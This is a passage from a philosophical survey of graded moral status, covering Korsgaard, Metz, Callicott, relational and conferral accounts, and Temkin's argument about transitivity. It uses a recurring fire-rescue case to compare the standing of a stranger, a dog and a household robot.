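
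Her explanation ranks losses rather than creatures. Preventing the stranger's death may take priority over preventing the dog's, but preventing the dog's death could take priority over preventing the stranger's broken finger. Singer gives a similar reason for saving a person who has more to lose. In Kagan's hierarchy, by contrast, a person's loss would count for more than a dog's even if the two losses were equally large.

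The difference could disappear, however. Korsgaard writes that something can matter to you only to the extent that there is a unified "you". Suppose this applies to every benefit and harm. Let *s* be a creature's degree of selfhood, and let *w* be how much a loss would matter to a fully unified self. The loss then matters to the creature by

*L* = *s* × *w*.

This has the same form as Kagan's formula, with selfhood in place of status. Korsgaard would still say the dog's loss matters less *to the dog*, while Kagan would say it counts for less because it is a dog's. But if each creature's selfhood equalled its status, a rescuer would make the same choices under either formula. Korsgaard can resist this conclusion by applying degrees of selfhood only to harms such as death, which destroy the self. She admits she is ambivalent about the whole idea.

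Her agreement with Taurek creates another difficulty. She says empathy should lead us to value each life as the creature living it does, as something of incomparable value. If we take the point of view of the dog in the fire, it isn't clear why its death should seem a smaller loss than the stranger's. Comparing a death with a missed piece of chocolate is easier, because the two harms differ in kind.

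Humans also differ in how unified their selves are. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard argues that infants and people with dementia are the same kind of being as other humans, since infants are at an early stage of life and people with dementia are impaired. Moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life. This protects their standing, but it does not show that death is as bad for them as for other humans. If the rescuer should save the stranger because her self is more unified than the dog's, the same reason would favour her over a person with advanced dementia. Korsgaard could avoid that result by considering how unified a self is over a whole life, but people severely impaired from birth would still be at a disadvantage.

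### Artificial agents with and without a point of view

Whether the household robot counts as one of Korsgaard's creatures depends on whether it has a point of view. If it has none, charging its battery is good for it only in the sense that sharpening is good for a knife. The ability to recharge and repair itself would not be enough, since plants also maintain themselves but have no final goods. The robot would have to experience a low battery as unwelcome. Korsgaard therefore disagrees with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who would accept a robot with the right moral powers as a person even if it felt nothing.

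A robot without a point of view can be important only to someone else, such as a child. In Kant's terms it has a price, meaning that something equivalent could replace it, although the child might refuse every substitute.

If the robot does experience the world as good or bad for itself, what it is made of makes no difference. Bernstein takes Korsgaard's theory to imply that such a machine would count as an animal and have moral claims. Saying that the stranger was more important than the robot would then make as little sense as saying that she was more important than the dog.

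The rescuer would still have to ask how much each stood to lose. A robot that lost all its memories every night might have less of a self than the dog, while one that had built plans and friendships over many years might have more. If a robot's self were more unified than any human's, Korsgaard's explanation of why we save the human would give the rescuer a reason to save the robot first.

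## Moral status graded by community

Korsgaard accepts that humans may matter more to other humans, but denies that this puts humans above anyone else. Two other philosophers do base a ranking on relationships. Thaddeus Metz grades beings by how far people could form a community with them. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott starts from the communities people already belong to, and ranks the duties that membership brings.

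### Subjects and objects of community

In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) draws on a maxim common in sub-Saharan thought, "A person is a person through other persons". In that tradition, it means that people become good by relating to others in the right way. Metz turns this idea about virtue into a theory of which beings matter morally.

Metz also reworks the great chain of being. In a chapter for Tosam and Masitera's collection *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), he explains that African philosophers have often ranked minerals, plants, animals, humans and ancestors by the strength of the divine energy in each. He wants a theory that people can accept without believing in this energy, so he ranks beings by their capacity for communal relationships instead.

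These relationships combine shared identity with solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and cooperate towards common goals. They show solidarity when they help one another for the other's sake and out of sympathy. Metz says English speakers would call this combination friendship, or love in a broad sense.

A being can be a subject of such a relationship, an object of it, or both. A subject identifies with others and cares for them. An object is something humans can include in a "we", sympathise with, and benefit or harm. The stranger in the fire can be both. Metz thinks a dog can only be an object, because people can befriend it but it can't act for their sake.

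Metz requires only the capacity for community because theories that require more leave too many beings out. In her early work on the ethics of care, Nel Noddings limited direct duties to those who do or would respond to a person's care, which excludes starving strangers in distant countries. A theory that required membership of an existing community would exclude hermits. For Metz, a being has the capacity if its nature and ours make a communal relationship possible. A sleeping person has it, as does an animal that everyone fears, but a rock does not because nothing can make it better or worse off.

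### The order that results

| Status | Beings | Role in communal relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Ordinary adult humans | Subject and object |
| Partial, higher | Humans with severe cognitive impairments; extreme psychopaths | Object, to a high degree |
| Partial, lower | Chimpanzees and gorillas, then most other warm-blooded animals, then fish | Object, to a lesser degree; the great apes may be subjects to some extent |
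| None | Rocks, shrubs, mosquitoes | Neither |

Metz holds that only large differences in capacity change a being's status, and he compares the levels of status to orbits. If people could befriend dogs only slightly more easily than cats, cats would be pulled into the same orbit as dogs. This lets him give many autistic people the same full status as everyone else. But the levels still need boundaries, so Metz faces the same charge of arbitrariness as other defenders of thresholds.

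Status matters most when interests conflict. Metz distinguishes urgent interests, such as staying alive, from trivial ones, such as enjoying a particular taste. If *U* stands for an urgent interest and *T* for a trivial one, his rules give

*U*(person) > *U*(severely impaired human) > *U*(animal) > *T*(person).

A person may therefore kill a pig if that is the only way to feed someone, but not merely because pork tastes good.

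Metz supports the ranking with forced choices. A bus driver who must hit either a mouse or an adult human should hit the mouse, and Metz thinks the human's higher status best explains why. Singer can explain the same choice by saying that the mouse has less to lose. Metz also imagines a hospital that can save either an ordinary person or a human with no awareness of other people. He doubts that readers would toss a coin, but this choice too might depend on how much each patient would lose by dying.

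### Alike inside, different in status

Metz's most distinctive claim is that a severely impaired human has a higher moral status than an animal with identical internal properties, a view moral individualists cannot hold. He argues that people are much more able to include such humans than such animals in a "we", since they do so more often and more intensely. In the 2023 chapter he adds that these humans are also more like us biologically, psychologically and socially.

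He applies similar reasoning to the beginning of life. A newborn may be biologically identical to a late-stage foetus, but it cries, looks people in the eye and lives among them. If this makes newborns much easier to befriend, they have a higher moral status than foetuses.

Motsamai Molefe objects that doing more for someone doesn't show that they have a higher status, since parents do more for their own children. Metz replies that he is asking what humans in general can do for a kind of being, not what one person does for a favourite. Molefe and Filip Maj also call Metz's view speciesist. Metz answers that a non-human with a nature like ours would rank as high as an impaired human.

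These replies don't show that people are *unable* to befriend animals to the same degree, since people may do it less because of habit or prejudice. Metz asks what people could do with full information, which removes some of this bias, but even well-informed people may find some creatures more lovable than others. He asks whether cute animals would outrank ugly ones but doesn't answer. If they would, a being's appearance affects its status. If not, Metz has to explain which human sympathies count.

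Other critics, Samuel and Fayemi, think Metz ranks impaired humans too low and that his theory would allow others to dominate them. He replies that partial status already protects their urgent interests against other people's trivial ones. But he accepts that the hospital should save the ordinary person, so his theory conflicts with the common belief that all humans have equal status.

### Whether a capacity to relate is intrinsic

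In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) reject the usual property-based criteria. Metz also calls his theory relational, but he still looks for a property that a being has, the capacity to relate. That capacity might even be an intrinsic property that we describe by its effects, just as salt is soluble because of its structure, even if it never touches water.

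We can apply Moore's test by imagining an exact duplicate of the stranger who is alone in the universe. She could still think in terms of "we" and care about others, and would lack only company. Her capacity to be a subject therefore seems intrinsic, much like the psychological capacities on Kagan's list. Flikschuh (2025) makes a related criticism in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, arguing that Metz rejects metaphysical foundations for morality but relies on them when he derives persons' moral status from properties that confer value.

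The capacity to be an object, by contrast, can be lost without any change in the being that has it. A key can lose its power to open a door because someone changes the lock. Likewise, if human nature changed so that nobody could sympathise with dogs, dogs would lose status even though they stayed the same. Metz's comparison of newborns and foetuses also works only if two beings that are alike inside can differ in this capacity.

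In Metz's theory, even the capacity to be a subject is partly relational, because the community has to be with us. Molefe imagines Martians who can befriend one another but can never interact with humans. Metz accepts that they would have no moral status in relation to us, since we could do nothing for them or to them, but they might still have dignity. An individualist would say that they have the same status as anyone else and we have no opportunity to respect it.

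The theory is therefore relational, but relations matter more in some parts of it than in others. Among beings we can meet, the step from partial to full status depends mainly on what a being can think and feel. Human sympathy matters more lower on the scale, where it places impaired humans above animals. An individualist could accept much of the account of full status, but not this ranking by sympathy.

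### Artificial subjects and objects

Wareham (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* that an artificial agent could have full moral status on Metz's account if it could be both a subject and an object. The main objection, which Wareham takes from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, is that a computer can only simulate caring about people.

Wareham replies that future agents might be partly organic. He adds that wrongly denying someone high status is worse than wrongly granting it, as the history of slavery suggests. He also thinks a convincing fake is practically impossible. He cites Mark Bedau's claim that an unthinking device able to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a human, would need to store more pieces of information than the universe has elementary particles.

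Bedau's claim is plausible for a machine that stores all its replies in advance. Language models generate their replies, and those replies can express sympathy fluently whether or not the models feel any. Wareham's appeal to caution is stronger, but it works best when granting status requires little sacrifice. In the fire, the stranger could die if the rescuer mistakes an unfeeling robot for a person.

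Wareham thinks artificial agents could also be objects of community. People can identify with machines, since audiences pity the androids in *Blade Runner* and some people treat robots as companions. But Metz also requires that an object's life can go better or worse, so a robot that feels nothing would seem to have no more moral status than a rock.

There are two ways to resist this conclusion. In *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, Coates argues that Metz is wrong to think his own theory limits status to sentient beings. Metz, discussing dead bodies, considers whether merely thinking of something as part of a "we" might give it partial status, below that of a living animal. If so, the child in the fire might claim the same partial status for the robot.

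Another African account gives more weight to actual relationships. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei use the ethics of *ubuntu* (humanness) to assess two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, has moral standing because of her relational qualities and social virtues. Adam, in *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and rational but has no close ties to particular people, so they do not consider him a person in the African sense. On Metz's account, Adam would need only the capacity to form such ties. In *Two Steps Forward*, a reply to the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon, Jecker and colleagues still argue that people should save humans before social robots, other things being equal.

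### Callicott's nested communities

In *The land ethic*, Callicott develops the "land ethic" that the American conservationist Aldo Leopold published in 1949. Callicott traces it to Charles Darwin, who thought that ethics began with affection between parents and offspring and widened as families joined into tribes and tribes into nations. Leopold extended ethics further by treating soils, waters, plants and animals as a community that humans belong to.

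On this view a person belongs at once to a family, a society, humankind and the community of life, and each membership brings duties. The view also has to account for domestic animals. The philosopher Mary Midgley pointed out that people have lived in mixed communities with animals since domestication. Callicott (1988), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, uses this idea to combine concern for individual animals and concern for ecosystems in one theory.

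The duties differ in kind as well as in strength. Murder threatens any human community, but the community of life depends on its members eating one another. Callicott therefore denies that killing a fellow member of that community is wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends on who kills what, why and how.

Leopold judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of life. William Aiken objected that this would give humans a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of their own species. Callicott answers that duties to nature add to our older duties without replacing them, just as becoming a citizen does not end a person's duties to her family.

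Callicott proposes two rules for settling conflicts between duties, and *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) examines them. The first gives priority to duties that arise from "more venerable and intimate" communities over duties from newer and more impersonal ones. The second gives priority to stronger interests over weaker ones, and it can override the first.

Suppose a town wants to cut down the last forest where a species of owl lives, to keep its sawmill open. Closeness favours the townspeople, who are fellow citizens and fellow humans. But if they could find other work, they would lose some income and a familiar way of life if the forest were spared, while the owls would die out if it were cut down. The owls' stronger interest then overrides closeness, and the town should leave the forest standing. If the people would starve without the timber, survival would be at stake on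 both sides and closeness would decide in their favour.

Metz also compares the urgency of interests before he compares the beings who have them. If any difference in strength overrides closeness, Callicott's rules give a transitive order of duties, in which closeness only breaks ties. If only a large difference overrides closeness, the order can be circular. For example, if a relative's interest has a strength of 1, a fellow citizen's 2 and a wild animal's 3, and a gap of at least 2 is needed to override closeness, then the relative comes before the citizen, the citizen before the animal, and the animal before the relative.

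*On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* objects that the rule of closeness is unclear, because Callicott does not explain how to identify and compare communities. "Venerable" and "intimate" can also rank communities differently. A new marriage is more intimate than a nation but much younger. The community of life is older than either, although people have only recently come to see it as a community.

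### Duties or beings

Even with clear rules, Callicott seems to rank duties rather than beings, because moral status depends on reasons everyone has and closeness gives reasons only to the people who are close.

Callicott could reply that everyone belongs to the widest communities. Every human would then have a stronger duty to other humans than to wild animals when the interests at stake are equal, which would give human agents a rough common ranking. That ranking would not settle how one person's dog compares with another person's friend.

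Callicott could also deny that beings have any rank apart from people's duties and feelings. *The Moral Worth of Creatures* (Benzoni, 2009) explains that he thinks humans are the source of all value, though not the only things that have it. Benzoni argues that this theory collapses into relativism. That charge applies less to Metz because he judges every being by the same standard, the capacities of characteristic humans, rather than by each person's own circle.

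### Two verdicts on the fire

On Metz's account, the stranger comes first because she has full status and her life is at stake. The dog comes next, and would have the same status if it were a stray. The robot comes last if nothing can go well or badly for it, but ranks with the stranger if it can truly befriend people. Metz allows that other considerations can affect the choice. Maj asks whether the driver of a car without brakes should hit a psychopathic murderer or the driver's own dog. Metz guesses that he too would spare the dog if the murderer were likely to kill again, and he counts a person's special obligation to a pet as relevant.

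Under Callicott's rules, closeness favours the dog, which shares the rescuer's home. The stranger has the stronger interest in living if she has more to lose by dying, as Singer and McMahan believe. That stronger interest would then override closeness. If the dog's interest in living were just as strong, the rescuer should save the dog, but a passer-by with no tie to it should save the stranger. A robot that feels nothing has no interests of its own, so the rescuer would have to consider only the child's interest in keeping it, which is weaker than the dog's interest in staying alive.

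## Moral status given by social practice

Metz has to know whether the household robot can care about people in order to rank it, and Callicott has to know whether it has interests. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think it is wrong to begin with these questions. In their view, a being's moral status comes from how people encounter it and from the practices they share, and claims about its inner life come afterwards.

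### The case against starting from properties

Those who think social practice gives moral status reject the following argument: a certain property, such as sentience, is enough for moral status; this being has the property; therefore it has moral status. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) doubts both premises. We cannot observe another being's consciousness, so we cannot be certain that a robot or an animal has it. We also have no "Book of Values" that lists the properties that confer status.

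An individualist can answer that we don't need certainty about inner states. A vet who sees a dog limp and whimper has good evidence that it is in pain, and Sebo's argument for the moral status of AI requires only a high enough probability of sentience. The doubt is more serious for machines. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) point out in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that we judge animals' inner states by their evolutionary kinship with us and their similar nervous systems, which we can't do for an artificial system. The doubt about the Book of Values also applies to relationships, since no such book lists them as a source of moral status. Coeckelbergh recognises this and warns that "relations" could become a new dogma.

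Coeckelbergh's other argument is about how people behave. Owners of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and elderly people who use Paro, a robot seal, know that these robots are machines. They still stroke them, talk to them as if to a baby or a pet, and take care not to let them fall. Anyone who judges moral status by properties has to call this behaviour a mistake, and Coeckelbergh thinks that calling it one doesn't help us understand it. He may be right, but explaining why people are gentle with Paro doesn't show that they owe it anything, any more than explaining why people cry at fictional deaths in films shows that they have duties to the characters.

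### Status from encounters

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that people normally decide first who matters and then find properties to justify the decision. They draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face calls for a response before we know what that person is like. Levinas had only humans in mind, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh extend the idea to animals and leave open whether a machine could have a "face" in this sense.

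Social relations, language and technology shape how people see another being before they encounter it. Industrial farming, for example, treats animals as raw material, so people come to see a pig as a "what" rather than a "who". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that people partly create moral status by declaring it, as a registrar marries two people by pronouncing them married.

History partly supports the claim that justifications come second. In *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, Phillips recalls that declarations of human equality long coexisted with the exclusion of women, the poor, the colonised and the enslaved, often on the ground that they lacked rationality. But an individualist can cite the same history, because women were always as rational as men, and pointing this out was one way to show that their exclusion was wrong.

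Critics also argue that this approach still depends on properties. The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that how we relate to a thing depends on what it is like. People would hardly cuddle Paro if it were a steel box that never moved. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties, and that the ones that matter are those a being appears to have within a relationship, not those it has in itself. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots*, a 2026 chapter, rejects their approach and defends a return to qualities such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness.

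### Whether practices produce a ranking

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask why humans should stand at the top of the moral hierarchy, with authority to decide the status of everything else. Hierarchies based on properties have helped people treat others as subhuman, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh expect a relational view to be more egalitarian.

People rank beings all the time through their social practices. A rabbit may be a pet in one house and food in the next. If its status comes from practice, it ranks high in the first house and low in the second, and has no rank apart from these. Each local ranking may be strict, but nothing combines them into one, and any of them can change as customs do. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh regard this flexibility as a strength.

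*More Equal Than Others* finds a hierarchy in relational theories too, and calls them "aristocratic" insofar as they give a high and equal status to all who count as capable of relationships. This description fits Metz, who requires such a capacity, better than Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who set no requirement for moral status.

Humans keep a special position as judges in Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's account. Coeckelbergh says that people discuss moral standing in human language, so their conclusions cannot be independent of human ways of seeing. Sætra calls the approach "neo-anthropocentric". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that it works as a mirror in which people can examine how they treat others. Judges also need not rank themselves highest, since people could decide that dolphins matter more than humans. But the dolphins would have no say, and people have an obvious interest in the outcome.

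### Relativism and conflict

Suppose one town treats dogs as family and another shoots them as pests. If social practice confers moral status, dogs seem to have high status in the first town and almost none in the second. Several critics, including the philosopher Vincent Müller, object that this is relativism.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that once a community has established a being's status, that status is a social fact that no individual can change by thinking otherwise. This explains why "anything goes" is false within each town, but not which town is right. They also favour pluralism, the view that cultures interpret shared norms differently. Pluralism helps only if the two towns share a norm about dogs, which they may not.

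The difficulty is greater because Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise some established practices, including factory farming. Coeckelbergh insists that some ways of ascribing status are better than others and that we must compare them case by case, but he gives no test for doing so.

This approach offers little guidance when beings compete for help, as in the fire. The stranger shouts, the dog barks and the robot calls out in a frightened voice. All three seem to demand a response, but the rescuer can respond to only one. Coeckelbergh avoids general claims such as "robots should be considered as others", because he thinks people must work out how to respond in particular encounters. The rescuer could follow custom and save the human, but that would rely on the habit of putting humans first, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh set out to question.

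### Measuring relationships

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, propose judging a social robot by how irreplaceable it is in a network of social relationships. They assess this by its place in people's interactions, how much people depend on its functions, and people's emotional connection to it.

The three measures can produce different rankings, so we need weights to combine them. A hospital robot that delivers medicine may score high on dependence and low on affection, while the child's robot does the reverse. Irreplaceability is also an odd basis for moral status. A company's old payroll software may be hard to replace, but nobody owes it anything. And if the child's robot had a perfect backup, it would be easier to replace and might lose status, even though the child loved it just as much.

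Pasandi and Pasandi sort people's interactions with AI systems into four tiers, each of which adds duties to those below it.

| Tier | Kind of interaction | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool use | Calculators, search engines | Ordinary product safety |
| 1 | Instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithms, coding assistants | Telling users that the system adapts to them |
| 2 | Affective relation | LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers came to believe was sentient | Responsibility for emotional effects; watching for dependence |
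| 3 | Deep bond | Replika, a companion app | Help for users before any change of personality; protection of vulnerable users |

A system's design largely determines its tier. One that remembers past conversations, mirrors the user's emotions and keeps a consistent personality belongs in at least Tier 2, and if it is explicitly designed as a companion, it belongs in Tier 3. Pasandi and Pasandi think the duties arise because the relationship is real for the human, and they do not claim that any current system is conscious.

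Replika is their best-documented example. About half of its users had designated the chatbot as a romantic partner. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, its maker removed the romantic features without warning. Users reported grief like that felt when a human relationship ends, and in one online forum the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent.

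This is good evidence that companies owe something to their users, but much weaker evidence that anyone owes something to Replika, because the duties in the table protect people and are not owed for Replika's own sake. At Tier 3, Pasandi and Pasandi add a reason that concerns the system itself, an appeal to caution like Wareham's. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely the system is to be conscious, and a user's attachment is little evidence of that. A conscious system used only for quick searches would be in Tier 0 but would need the precaution just as much.

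### Attachment by design

A manufacturer can give a robot a name, a memory and an affectionate voice. Pasandi and Pasandi observe that companies choose such features to keep users engaged. If the resulting attachment raised the robot's own moral status, a company could raise the rank of its products with a software update. The child's robot might then outrank an equally unfeeling robot not designed to be loved. The company could profit if customers came to think it wrong to cancel a companion's subscription. On Liu and Wang's criterion, it could also raise a robot's status by not letting owners back it up.

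The reply that properties matter as they appear to us makes this objection harder to answer, because manufacturers control how their products appear. Pasandi and Pasandi can answer it more easily, because a company that makes its product more lovable moves it into a higher tier and takes on more duties. This works because the tiers mainly measure the designer's responsibility, not the machine's worth.

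Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could say that status depends on a whole society's practices, and that a society can learn to distrust affection manufactured by a company. But the society would need a reason for that distrust. People bred dogs to be good companions, and few think this counts against the dogs. The obvious difference is that a dog can suffer and a robot may feel nothing, but that is a difference in their properties.

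### Human equality as a conferred status

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh use social practice to question humans' rank, while the philosopher Suzy Killmister uses it to explain why all humans have the same rank. In *Constructing Moral Equality*, she writes for people who already believe in human equality but cannot find a property that all humans have to the same degree. She suggests that they stop looking for one, because equality is a status that people give one another.

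Killmister models her account of "human" on "eligible voter". Lawmakers set the voting age at eighteen partly because of how mature people typically are at that age, but an adult who knows nothing about politics gets the same single vote as a professor of government. "Eligible voter" is a social kind, a category that people create by deciding who belongs to it and what its members may do. Killmister thinks "human" is also a social kind. On her account, it includes every member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and all of them are entitled to equal worth, equal consideration of their interests and the same basic rights.

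This is how beings whose capacities vary by degree can all have the same rank. Their capacities may help explain why people created the status and why it includes a right to education, but they do not determine how much of the status each person has. Better measurement of minds might divide the single level on which Kagan puts ordinary adults, but it would not divide Killmister's, just as a better test of political knowledge would not give anyone a second vote.

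Conferral also changes the argument about thresholds. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* asks why a tiny difference in capacity should matter so much. Killmister doesn't need a difference in capacity to justify the boundary, because people chose it and can defend it by its effects. She thinks any attempt to draw a moral line within the human species would almost certainly end in tragedy.

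Killmister leaves open whether people also have entitlements because of their natural properties. If they do, whether people end up equal depends on how these entitlements combine with those the community confers. Suppose one person's natural properties entitle them to 3 units and another's to 5, and the community confers 10 on each. If the two kinds of entitlement are added, the totals are 13 and 15, and the inequality remains. If the conferred status instead raises everyone below it to the same level, both people have 10. Killmister's phrase "levelling up" suggests the second reading, which gives equality only if nobody's natural entitlements exceed the conferred level.

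### Whether people have conferred it

Killmister cites human rights institutions, which treat every member of the species as an equal, as evidence that this status exists. She also notes that people rarely deny equality in public. Opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement usually answer that all lives matter, not that Black lives matter less. Striking sanitation workers in Memphis carried signs reading "I am a man", which would have made little sense unless being human already implied equal standing. Discrimination continues because people also belong to other social kinds, such as race and gender, that carry unequal ranks.

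People can create a status without realising it. Killmister borrows Searle's example of subjects who obey a king because they believe God chose him. Their obedience makes him king even if the belief is false. The example is less reassuring than she intends, because subjects who lost their faith might stop obeying. Money is a better comparison for her purpose, since most people know that its value is conventional and still use it. She admits that a community could withdraw equal status from some humans, and treats this as a reason to protect the institutions that uphold that status.

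It is harder to explain why anyone should respect a status that people invented. Killmister compares it with promising. Someone who makes a promise must keep it because she promised, not because promising is a useful custom. But a custom creates such duties only if it is justified. Patriarchy gives men a higher rank, but nobody has a duty to defer to them because patriarchy is unjustified. Killmister therefore has a general test for practices, which Coeckelbergh lacks.

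Killmister suggests two ways in which the practice of human equality could pass this test. Living together as equals may be good in itself, or the benefits of the practice, such as human rights, may outweigh harms such as the belief that animals are lesser beings. She concedes that she soon runs out of arguments for the first reason. The second may assume the equality it is meant to support, because weighing benefits against harms requires deciding how much each person's benefits and harms count. If they count equally, people already had some kind of equality before anyone conferred it.

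### Animals and machines outside the status

Killmister admits that conferring equality only on humans is somewhat speciesist. She compares it with kinship, which brings special duties but no superiority, so humans can owe one another equal treatment without ranking above animals. Her account allows that some animals may be our moral superiors. It therefore gives all humans the same rank without showing that this rank is the highest, so it doesn't support most people's belief that humans outrank dogs.

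If people set the boundary, they could also move it. A society could give dogs or artificial agents moral status if the wider practice were justified. For a robot that feels nothing, the justification would have to come from benefits to others.

Artificial agents could also affect the status of humans. *Dangerous liaisons* considers what social AI means for philosophers who derive human moral status from the practices through which people come to value one another. If people began to engage in those practices with chatbots, taking part in them would no longer set humans apart. Killmister avoids this problem because, on her account, people belong as members of the species, whether or not they take part in any practice.

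Animals could have a higher social rank than they do now without having the same rank as humans. Relational egalitarians, philosophers who object to social hierarchies such as caste, have written almost entirely about humans. In *Relational equality and the status of animals*, Magaña and Cass ask whether the same concern applies to animals. People have at different times worshipped animals as gods, killed them as pests and, in Australia's failed campaign against emus, fought them as enemies.

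Magaña and Cass discuss three obstacles to extending relational justice to animals. Animals cannot treat us as equals in return, they seem to have no sense of self-worth that a low rank could injure, and many philosophers deny that they are our moral equals. Magaña and Cass argue that these obstacles rest on a mistaken idea of what relational justice demands. Another response would be to dispute the facts, for instance by arguing that some animals do have a sense of self-worth.

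Other work on animals helps with the first two. In *Relational nonhuman personhood*, Delon argues that we can wrong a being that lacks moral competence, and that membership of a shared community can make some animals persons. If so, justice need not depend on equal treatment in return. On self-worth, *Why Our Attitudes to Animal Minds Matter for Justice* argues that social status affects animals' interests even if they are unaware of it. For example, a handler who regards a service dog as equipment rather than as somebody will treat its stubbornness as a training failure and may not notice that it is tired.

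On the third obstacle, Magaña and Cass say that a relational view of justice can apply to animals even if they are not our moral equals, and they distinguish "relational proportionality" from a view that asks only for sufficiency. Proportionality presumably means that a being's social standing should match its moral status. A hierarchy could then still be unjust to an animal of lower moral status if people ranked the animal lower than that status warranted. Leaving the dog in an empty building because "it's only a dog" could be unjust in this way, though saving the stranger before the dog would not necessarily be.

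## Whether value that varies with the comparison or the valuer gives a consistent order

The idea that an animal's social standing should match its moral status assumes that moral status puts beings in a consistent order. That assumption may be false if a being's value changes with what we compare it with, or if it depends on valuers who disagree. In either case the ranking can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

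Someone with circular preferences, who prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A, will pay to exchange C for B, pay again to exchange B for A, and pay a third time to get C back. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, calls this "money pump" the leading argument in economics for thinking that rational preferences are transitive. Everyday choices also rely on transitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer choosing among seven cars who test-drives two, then compares the better one with the next car until none are left. Six comparisons are enough if "better than" is transitive, but otherwise a car the buyer rejected early on might be better than the final choice.

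### Temkin's two views

On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its internal features. We can then judge each outcome by itself and give it a single number, which makes "better than" transitive. It also follows that a third outcome cannot affect how two others compare, a principle known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

On the Essentially Comparative View, an outcome's value can vary with the alternatives because they affect which factors matter or how much they matter. The factors that put A above B and B above C may then be irrelevant to comparing A with C, so we have no reason to expect A to be above C.

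Whether inequality makes an outcome worse may depend on what we compare the outcome with. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, explains this with a case from Derek Parfit. Everyone in population A is very well off. Population A+ adds an equal number of people who are worse off but still have good lives. Population B contains the same people as A+, all at one level slightly above the average in A+. Suppose that inequality isn't bad when it arises only because extra people exist. Inequality then counts against A+ when we compare it with B, but not when we compare it with A. A+ can therefore be better than A, and B better than A+, without B being better than A, since nobody in B lives as well as people do in A.

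Temkin allows that people can use "better than" so that it is transitive by definition, as the philosopher John Broome does. But Temkin is asking which outcome we have most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank as more desirable. A definition can't settle whether that relation is transitive, because the answer depends on what goodness is like.

### Torture and mosquito bites

Temkin's best-known examples are spectrum arguments, which join two extremes by many small steps. One question he has asked thousands of people is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. By his estimate, over 95 per cent choose the shorter, slightly worse pain.

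The second question concerns two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which leaves no memory or lasting damage. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Again, over 95 per cent agree that the life without torture is better, however long the two lives are.

Suppose we start with the life that includes two years of torture and, at each step, make the pain slightly milder and several times longer, until the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. Given the answers to the first question, each life in this series is better than the next. Transitivity then implies that the life with two years of torture is better than the life with one extra bite a month, which nearly everyone denies.

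Temkin attributes the conflict to people using different criteria for different comparisons. When two pains are nearly equally bad, people roughly multiply intensity by duration. When one pain would ruin part of a life and the other would hardly matter, they refuse to multiply. They therefore judge the torture by one standard against its neighbour in the series and by another against the mosquito bites, as the Essentially Comparative View allows. On the Internal Aspects View, as Temkin describes it, each life would have one number and no circle could arise.

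Polls of lecture audiences are good evidence of what people are inclined to say, but weaker evidence that all of it is true. The series also requires lives far longer than anyone can imagine, although Temkin thinks similar arguments work when many people suffer at the same time. A utilitarian who adds up pain can reject the second answer and say that enough mosquito bites would be worse than the torture. Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that we must give up either transitivity or one of the two common answers, and says he can't decide which.

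### From outcomes to beings

Temkin is writing about outcomes, but the same logic applies to beings. If the factors that matter vary from one pair of beings to another, a ranking of beings can be circular. In *Reply to Persson*, which concerns a related dispute, Temkin (2014) replaces "objects" with "outcomes" and says that the change does not affect the substance.

The intuitive support carries over less easily to the fire. There, the capacity to plan might put the stranger above the dog, and the capacity to feel might put the dog above the robot. The ranking would be circular only if some other factor put the robot above the stranger, and it is hard to think of a plausible one.

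Groups of beings offer a closer parallel to the torture case, because they let us trade numbers against capacities. Suppose we can save either one person or a thousand slightly less capable creatures, then either those thousand or a million slightly simpler ones, and so on down to an enormous number of ants. Someone might favour the larger group at every step but refuse to let the person die to save any number of ants. Their preferences would form a circle, but it concerns which rescue is better, so it doesn't show that the rank of a single person, dog or ant is unstable.

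### Whether rejecting transitivity helps

Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that we can keep that view despite Temkin's examples. Some of those examples rely on a person-affecting principle, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, ignoring anyone who exists in only one of the two. Muñoz gives a case with these levels of well-being:

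| Person | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

World A is better than World B because Alan, the only person in both, is better off in A. Likewise, B is better than C because Betty is better off in B, and C is better than A because Chico is better off in C.

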